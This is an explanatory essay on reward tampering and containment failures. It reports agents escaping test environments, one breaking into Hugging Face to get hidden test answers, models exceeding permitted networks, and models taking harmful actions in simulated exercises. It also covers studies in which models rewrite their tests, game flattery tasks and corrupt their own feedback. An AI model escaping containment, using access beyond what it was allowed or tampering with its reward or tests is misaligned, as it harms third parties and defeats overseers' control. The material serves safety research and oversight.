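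OpenAI also had two failures. In July, one of its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get the hidden answers to the test, as Scientific American reported. On September 20, an agent in a training run reached the public internet, although its web traffic should have gone only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company on the assumption that failed: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

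The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different kind of failure in tests that began on July 25. The institute had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and the prompt listed which networks they could attack. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond those limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another company's models.

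| Case | Separation that people assumed | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Four tests of Claude models | The test had no connection to the internet | A misconfiguration left the connection open |
| OpenAI test, July 2026 | The agent could not leave the test environment | The agent found an unexpected way out |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | The agent could reach only a stored copy of the web | The network filter had a gap |
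| UK AISI tests, from July 2026 | The models would attack only the permitted networks | Only the prompt set this limit |

An instruction belongs on an information link in the diagram because the agent observes it. It may change what the agent decides, but it doesn't remove any arrows from the agent's actions to the world. A prompt stating that there is no internet connection doesn't remove any such arrow either, and it may make a model less careful about what it does online.

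Anthropic also had difficulty finding out afterwards which separations had failed. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. OpenAI had improved its security after July, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the improvements were insufficient.

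OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes the company made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. These tests can reveal a path that the engineers overlooked, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the July incident showed that isolation alone was inadequate.

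OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's long-term aim is a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A causal diagram could help organise such an argument, because each missing arrow is a premise that needs its own evidence.

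These failures resemble the variant of BoMAI's room that has an internet connection. For the agent that broke into Hugging Face, the path was

$$\text{action}_1\to\text{outside system}\to\text{answers seen}\to\text{action}_2\to\text{score}$$

This path runs through a later action that serves the same objective, so by Everitt and Hutter's rule the agent had an incentive to get better information, not to tamper with its reward. The scoring rule and its inputs stayed intact. An incentive for information can still lead to serious harm, as with the assistant that presses a busy user for an answer.

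The developers had tried to cut only the first part of the path, from the action to the outside system, so the second part, from the answers to the score, remained. A test whose answers were not online would have depended less on the barrier.

### Finding agents by experiment

Analysts usually decide by inspection which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a way to determine this by experiment. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

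"Discovering Agents" distinguishes a variable from its mechanism, the rule that determines the variable from its parents in the graph. In its method, an experimenter changes one mechanism, lets the system adapt, and checks which other mechanisms have changed. A thermometer responds to heat by the same rule whatever its reading is used for, but a trained policy may change when its actions have new consequences.

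In outline, the procedure has three steps:

1. Change each mechanism in turn and record which other mechanisms respond. This identifies the variables whose rules adapt.
2. For each variable whose mechanism causes a response, cut that variable's effects on everything downstream and repeat the experiment. If the policy still responds, it treats the variable as an end in itself, so the variable is a utility node. If the response disappears, the variable was only a means.
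3. Use the remaining responses to match decisions with utilities, and so determine how many agents there are and what each one optimises.

In the meter example, when tampering jams the meter with probability 0.7, an agent that maximises the reading works honestly, and so does one that maximises completed tasks. If the experimenter raises that probability to 1 and retrains both, the first agent tampers while the second still works. The change lets the experimenter distinguish two agents that had behaved identically.

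The first agent might still be jamming the meter only because a high reading brings more electricity. To check this, the experimenter makes the power supply independent of the reading and repeats the test. If the agent still jams the meter, the reading is a utility node.

Retraining tests the training process and the model together. If the model is not retrained and only receives information that the meter has changed, it may behave differently. The experimenter also chooses which variables to test, so an engineer who believed that a test had no internet connection would probably not have included the connection.

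Anthropic ran a related experiment without retraining the models. It restarted them from chosen points in the transcripts after editing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, mostly carried on when the edits made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked significantly less often when the edits suggested nobody had authorised the attack.

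These experiments show what information affected each model's choices. They don't identify a utility node, because Anthropic changed what the models observed but not how their actions produced results.

### Reward as a description and reward as a goal

Everitt and colleagues call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction". After training ends, developers usually freeze the model's parameters and stop sending it rewards. The model may still act as if it were maximising its training reward, in which case the diagram can predict what it does. Everitt and colleagues take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, treating a system as an agent with goals whenever this predicts its behaviour well, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to those goals.

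This reading has acknowledged limits. It assumes the agent knows what kind of situation it is in, either by design or from earlier training. It is less useful for errors caused by limited reasoning or by inputs chosen to confuse the system. It also fits poorly if a system modifies itself, or breaks, in a way that makes it less goal-directed.

The agent that broke into Hugging Face behaved much as the "as if" reading predicts. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing it as "hyperfocused" on maximising its score. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits in the sense that the agent went far beyond what OpenAI intended, though he did not mean that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

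Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* disputes the step from being trained on reward to wanting it. In a simple policy-gradient method, the change to the model's parameters after an action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The reward $r$ is a multiplier that determines how much more likely the action becomes. Nothing in the formula requires the model to represent $r$ or to care about it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin might come to care about rubbish, tidy floors or its owner's approval, and any of these could produce the same rewarded behaviour.

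Actions that the model never takes get no reinforcement, however much reward they would bring. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 and tampering earns 1, and let $p$ be the model's current probability of tampering. The average push towards tampering is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(1-0.8)$$

This is 0.05 when $p$ is one half, but about 0.00002 when $p$ is one in ten thousand. Tampering is optimal in both cases, but training moves towards it 2,500 times more slowly in the second. Turner adds that a capable agent might deliberately avoid tampering, because it could foresee that the resulting reward would change what it cares about.

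The argument does not apply to current-reward-function agents, because their reward function is their goal by construction. For a learned policy, the usual reply is that its inner goal may not matter much, because once the policy tampers even occasionally, training can make tampering more common. This happened to the ordinary learners in REALab and in MONA's camera grid.

Ajeya Cotra made a stronger case in 2022, arguing that a model that understands it is in training may learn to do whatever earns a good evaluation. She called this playing the training game. A model trained on thousands of tasks encounters many different goals, but every task has some way of assigning a score, so trying to satisfy whatever assigns the score could work on all of them.

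The two views differ on what a model will do when it first gets a chance to tamper. A model that pursues reward should tamper as soon as it predicts that doing so would increase its reward, while a model in which training has only reinforced particular ways of working may ignore the chance. Past training rewards can't show which view is correct, just as BoMAI can't determine from its record of honest work whether its reward is what the operator enters or what a memory cell later holds.

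### Evidence from first chances to tamper

Experiments on tampering can separately test whether tampering would raise the reward (incentive), whether a model can carry it out (ability), and whether the model does so without anyone training or telling it to (disposition).

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward, but only after training that encouraged milder misconduct. They trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery of a user's political views. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward, which it had not had in training. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. Retraining it not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training it to be harmless.

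The result suggests that learning to game one kind of score can lead a model to tamper with the reward function itself. However, this older model rarely tampered, even though doing so would have increased its reward every time. It remained unclear whether a model would develop the same tendency without the special training.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao tested newer models on a set of small grids that researchers had designed in 2017 to study safety problems in reinforcement learning. Each model read the grid as text and chose its moves. In Tomato Watering, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and it can make all of them look watered by standing on a certain tile, which is reward-input tampering. The hidden reward counts only tomatoes that really have water.

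| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

The gap for GPT-5-mini is what one would expect from an agent that used the false view. But the prompts described only the grid, the agent and the available moves, not the task or what earned reward. A model that wandered onto the special tile for no reason would show the same kind of gap. The experiment therefore shows that the incentive exists in the grid and that some models collect the false reward, but it is weak evidence that they tend to seek it.

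Results on another grid, Absent Supervisor, give a reason to doubt that the models were pursuing reward at all. The agent loses observed reward for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, so a reward maximiser would take the long way under supervision and the shortcut otherwise. All four models preferred the shortcut in both cases. GPT-5-mini received an observed reward of 28.09 out of a possible 40 or so.

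Good behaviour in these grids can be equally misleading. In a test of whether agents resist interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden reward of 41.27 and an observed reward of −1.64. But the model did not know that interruption was possible, so it had not accepted it in any useful sense. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect, and after it walked onto the tile and was interrupted, it concluded that it had picked the object up.

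Part of the problem was that the models had to infer their task. In a boat-racing grid, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden reward of −9.06 without instructions and 21.96 when Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps. The Thinking version reached 48.42 without instructions, so the lack of a stated goal doesn't fully explain the Instruct version's low score. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one rewarding tile, even after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth.

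Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the grids, not including Tomato Watering. Training raised observed reward but did not improve hidden reward and sometimes lowered it. The models were already capable enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before discovering the safer one. This fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens what a model already does. An analyst who assumed optimal behaviour would therefore have missed why the models failed.

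### Models that can change their tests

Wu and Tang (2026) tested reward-function tampering more directly in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to solve programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all its tests. The researchers gave the models permission to rewrite the tests but never suggested doing so.

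Both models went through the same three phases in each of five training runs:

1. For about the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests but gained little. The new tests still checked the answers, and the models' own programs failed them.
2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with limited success.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, and this time they replaced the checks with commands that only printed text. This nearly always paid, and tampering came to dominate.

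The models had an incentive to tamper from the start. A model whose programs always compile and are correct a fifth of the time would average a reward of $0.5+0.2\times3=1.1$ from honest work and get 3.5 from successful tampering. Even with a success rate of three fifths, honest work would average only 2.3. But when Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, did return to it. Tampering also came back sooner when they limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update.

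The path criterion correctly identifies the tests as something the models could gain by changing. It doesn't predict that one model would stay honest on easier problems, because that depended on which behaviour training happened to reinforce. The experiment therefore tests how training responds to an incentive, and it shows that even small models can tamper. It is weaker evidence about whether they are disposed to tamper, because the first rewrites contained ordinary checks and may have come from a harmless habit of writing tests along with code.

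Wu and Tang also looked inside the models for activity associated with taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator, and knowing that an evaluation is under way. Activity associated with shortcuts tracked the tampering most closely, which Wu and Tang interpret as opportunism more than deliberate strategy. This is some evidence against the view that a tampering model reasons about its evaluator, though it comes from only two small models and one kind of tampering.

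### Models that influence their own feedback

Most chatbots learn from people's preferences between pairs of answers. The model being trained usually writes those answers, which creates the path

$$\text{answers}\to\text{preferences}\to\text{reward model}\to\text{reward}$$

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested whether a model could use this path to strengthen an unwanted bias. They built a version of Qwen2.5-7B that often gave good answers containing the word "AI" and poor answers without it. In 41.21% of the comparisons, the preferred answer was good and contained "AI", while the rejected one did not contain it. The reverse happened in 0.12%.

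GPT-4.1 acted as the judge, and when two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. A survey of people produced the same pattern as the main experiment. The reward model nevertheless learned to favour the word, because a preference records which answer is better but not why. After training with either of two standard methods, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to about 100%.

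Hahm and colleagues used a method that picks the best of several answers and found similar effects for brand promotion, political propaganda and statements about self-preservation. The effect disappeared when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. Existing remedies did not fully solve the problem without making the answers worse.

This study shows that a model's answers can corrupt the feedback that trains it, but the researchers deliberately trained the model to produce those answers. It does not show that any model would do so by itself. The model doesn't need to aim to influence its training, since a chance correlation between quality and bias would have the same effect. An analysis of control incentives could miss such a case because it identifies influence that benefits the agent, and here the influence may be only a side effect.

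### Disposition in newer models

Anthropic's September assessment includes tests of whether more recent models will cross boundaries to complete a task, which is related to reward tampering but distinct from it. In one simulated exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time.

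These tests measure what the models are inclined to do, since nobody told them to leave the permitted systems. But the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the rates imply for real systems.

It is also hard to tell what the models believed in the original incidents. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as simulated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on that reasoning. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the same evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise it as real. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

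Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task and that they had acted recklessly. It found no sign of goals beyond the task. An agent with a correct world-model and little concern for outside harm could behave much like one that sincerely believes it is in a simulation. An analyst has to distinguish the two to draw the right diagram, because better information would correct only the second.

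An analyst also can't assume that a model maximises a reward mentioned in its prompt. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two language models and found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. This doesn't show that the models were indifferent to the promised rewards, since they may already have been trying as hard as they could.

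### How good the evidence is

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of dangerous AI behaviour. They assessed whether each study measured the behaviour it claimed to measure, covered that behaviour fully, and produced results that would hold in realistic conditions. They judged the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that reward hacking is unlikely.

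The grade rests on the experiment by Denison and colleagues and on a second study, which found that reasoning models exploited flaws in how researchers had specified their tasks. Both found reward hacking, but in models given special training or particular prompts. Uuk and colleagues therefore think the main open question is now whether models are disposed to hack rewards in natural conditions, rather than whether they can.

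Their review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it excludes the 2026 training experiments and the containment failures. Those failures have some of the realism that the earlier studies lacked, because the models acted on real systems and nobody had planned for them to do so. But most happened in cybersecurity tests, where the models' task was to attack something and the usual safeguards were often absent. The exception was OpenAI's September case, which happened during a search task in training.

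Better evidence may be hard to get because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, responsible researchers may be unable to study the most dangerous behaviours in fully realistic conditions. For example, they would have to leave a real path to the outside world open to find out what a model would do with it.
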